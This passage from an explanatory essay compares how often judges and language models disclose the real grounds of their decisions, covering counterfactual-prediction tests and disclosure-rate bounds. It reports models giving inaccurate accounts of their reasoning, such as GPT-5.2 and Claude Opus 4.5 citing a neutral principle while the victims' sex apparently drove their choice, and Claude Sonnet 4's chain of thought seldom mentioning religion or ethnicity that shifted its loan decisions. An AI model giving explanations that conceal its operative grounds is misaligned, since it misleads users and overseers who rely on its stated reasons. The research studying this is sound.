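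Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that hint tests become less informative as models improve, because strong models fall for fewer hints. It quotes the model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic acknowledged that it had no workable test dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning.

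They gave 18 models short profiles and asked for a yes-or-no judgment, for example whether a patient had heart disease. Five other models then predicted each model's answer for a similar profile that differed in one or two features. They did this once knowing only the original answer, and once with the explanation as well. If A₀ is their accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it, the score is

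(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. A rise from 70% to 79%, for instance, gives 0.09/0.30 = 30%.

Explanations helped for all 18 models, with scores from 11% to 37%. They also helped more than explanations a different model had written for the same answer, which suggests that a model's account of its own decision contains some information that outsiders lack.

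Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. The victims' sex seems to have been an operative ground, although the stated principle was neutral. Each model answered each version only once, so chance could explain a single example like this.

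These examples were not typical. In an income prediction task, changing a person's sex or race did not make a misleading explanation more likely, but changing their level of education made one about 40% more likely. Mayne and colleagues think most of these failures come from the difficulty of describing how a complicated factor matters, rather than from an effort to hide social bias.

Reasons can score well without disclosing a particular ground. If the altered cases vary 20 facts and the reasons explain how 19 of them matter, the reasons will greatly improve predictions even if they never mention the twentieth, birthplace. But the method is useful for comparing models with judges because it doesn't require the same decision-maker to decide the same case again. Researchers could test whether lawyers who had read a judge's earlier opinions predicted that judge's rulings in similar cases better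 than lawyers who hadn't.

Mayne and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the strongest models available at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, which neither Mayne's group nor Gema's tested.

### A ceiling on judges' disclosure

Without knowing which judges a factor influenced, researchers can still count how many mention it and estimate how many it influenced. Let m be the share who mention the factor, q the share whose decision it changed, and D the disclosure rate. The judges who were influenced and also mention the factor cannot outnumber all those who mention it, so D is at most m/q. If m and q add up to more than 1, some judges must belong to both groups, which sets a minimum. Together,

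max(0, (m + q − 1)/q) ≤ D ≤ min(1, m/q).

The maximum disclosure rate is useful only when judges mention a factor less often than it influences them. In the American version of the war crimes appeal, the judges generally cited the precedent, which had no detectable effect, so their disclosure rate for precedent could be anything. The minimum is useful when nearly all judges mention a factor. If 95% of judges cite a defendant's criminal record and it changes 30% of decisions, they disclose it in at least 83% of those decisions. But they may cite it only out of habit.

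In the Chinese version of the appeal, 29% of the judges mentioned the precedent. Replacing the weakly favorable precedent with the strongly favorable one lowered the share who upheld the conviction from 82% to 40%. If the stronger precedent pushed judges only toward acquittal, then q is 0.42, and the disclosure rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.29/0.42, or 69%.

This calculation overstates the ceiling because it assumes that judges who received the strong precedent mentioned it as often as the others mentioned theirs. Liu and colleagues printed the reasons of all 48 judges, and only two of the ten with the strong precedent mentioned it, which lowers the ceiling to 0.20/0.42, or 48%.

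The judges' reasons allow an even tighter limit. If the precedent pushed judges only toward acquittal, everyone it influenced must be among the six who reversed the conviction. Only one of those six cited it, so the limit is 0.10/0.42, or about 24%. The other judge who mentioned it upheld the conviction and said that the precedent did not settle the case. If the precedent led that judge to uphold the conviction, the average effect would require another 10% of judges to have moved toward acquittal, and the limit would be (0.10 + 0.10)/(0.42 + 0.20), or 32%.

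These ceilings are all uncertain because they are based on only ten judges. If the true effect were 20 points instead of 42, the ceiling of 24% would rise to 50%. A smaller effect is quite plausible, since Spamann et al. could barely detect any effect of precedent among 299 judges in seven countries. Chinese judges also have an official reason not to cite precedent, so their silence is weak evidence of how open they would be about a ground the rules allowed them to mention.

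None of the 32 American judges mentioned the defendant's characteristics in their reasons, so m is zero and the disclosure rate among them is zero, whichever of them the characteristics influenced. The rate among all federal judges could be higher. If 8.9% of them would mention the characteristics, a sample of 32 would still include none who did about 5% of the time, because 0.911³² is about 0.05. Dividing 8.9% by the 45-point gap that Spamann and Klöhn found gives 20%, so the experiment does not exclude a disclosure rate up to about that level.

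That limit also depends on the size of the gap. If the true gap were 20 points, the limit would be about 45%. If sympathy does not affect the decisions, there is no disclosure rate to measure. This may be true of the car accident experiment, in which Klerman and Spamann found no evidence of a sympathy effect.

One Chinese judge came close to citing such a ground. The judge upheld Vuković's conviction and wrote that Vuković had "spoken arrogantly," which may refer to the attitude the researchers had given him. This appears to be the only such remark in the 48 sets of reasons. One of the 23 judges who had Vuković is 4.3%, and dividing that by the 23-point gap between the defendants gives a ceiling of 19%, though the gap itself could be due to chance.

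### Judges and models on improper factors

The closest model results concern the religion and ethnicity of loan applicants, which, like the personality of a defendant, should not affect the decision.

| Decision-maker | Factor | Text examined | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 US judges | Sympathetic or unsympathetic defendant | Written reasons | 0%, with up to about 20% not excluded |
| 48 Chinese judges | Same | Brief written reasons | At most about 19%, if the gap is real |
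| Claude Sonnet 4 | Applicant's religion | Chain of thought | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Applicant's ethnicity | Chain of thought | 1.7% |

All four figures are low, and they overlap too much to show whether judges or the model disclose more. They also come from different procedures. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded every factor that the model cited more often than their 30% cutoff. Of the entries in their results with no reported bias, 83% have none because the model cited the factor too often to qualify. The model's disclosure rate across all the improper factors that influence it must therefore be higher than its rate for the factors they kept.

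Other differences make the model look more open than it would under the judges' procedure. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as disclosed if the reasoning for either version cited the factor, whereas each judge wrote only one set of reasons. A rate of 12.4% for pairs means between 6.2% and 12.4% for single texts. Arcuschin and colleagues also counted denials as disclosure, and they read the chain of thought instead of a final statement of reasons.

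Applying the judges' formula to the model would not settle the matter, because religion has only a 3.7-point effect. A ceiling of 20% would require the model to mention religion in at most 0.74% of all its responses (0.20 × 3.7%). The formula worked for the American judges because the gap was large and there were no mentions. For small effects, researchers have to run each file through the model many times, find the files where the factor clearly shifts the decision, and read the reasons given in them.

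A valid comparison of the judges and the model needs a factor that influences both in the same kind of case. Both would have to write final reasons of similar length at the same stage, and the same people would have to code them by the same rule, without knowing who wrote which. The researchers would also have to choose the factor before they knew how often the judges or the model cited it. The war crimes appeal meets some of these conditions, since GPT-4o decided the same file as the judges. But the defendant's personality had no detectable effect on GPT-4o, so there are no decisions known to have been influenced by it from which to calculate a disclosure rate. Researchers would first have to find a model that responds to the defendant, or write a new file in which a fact such as religion influences both.
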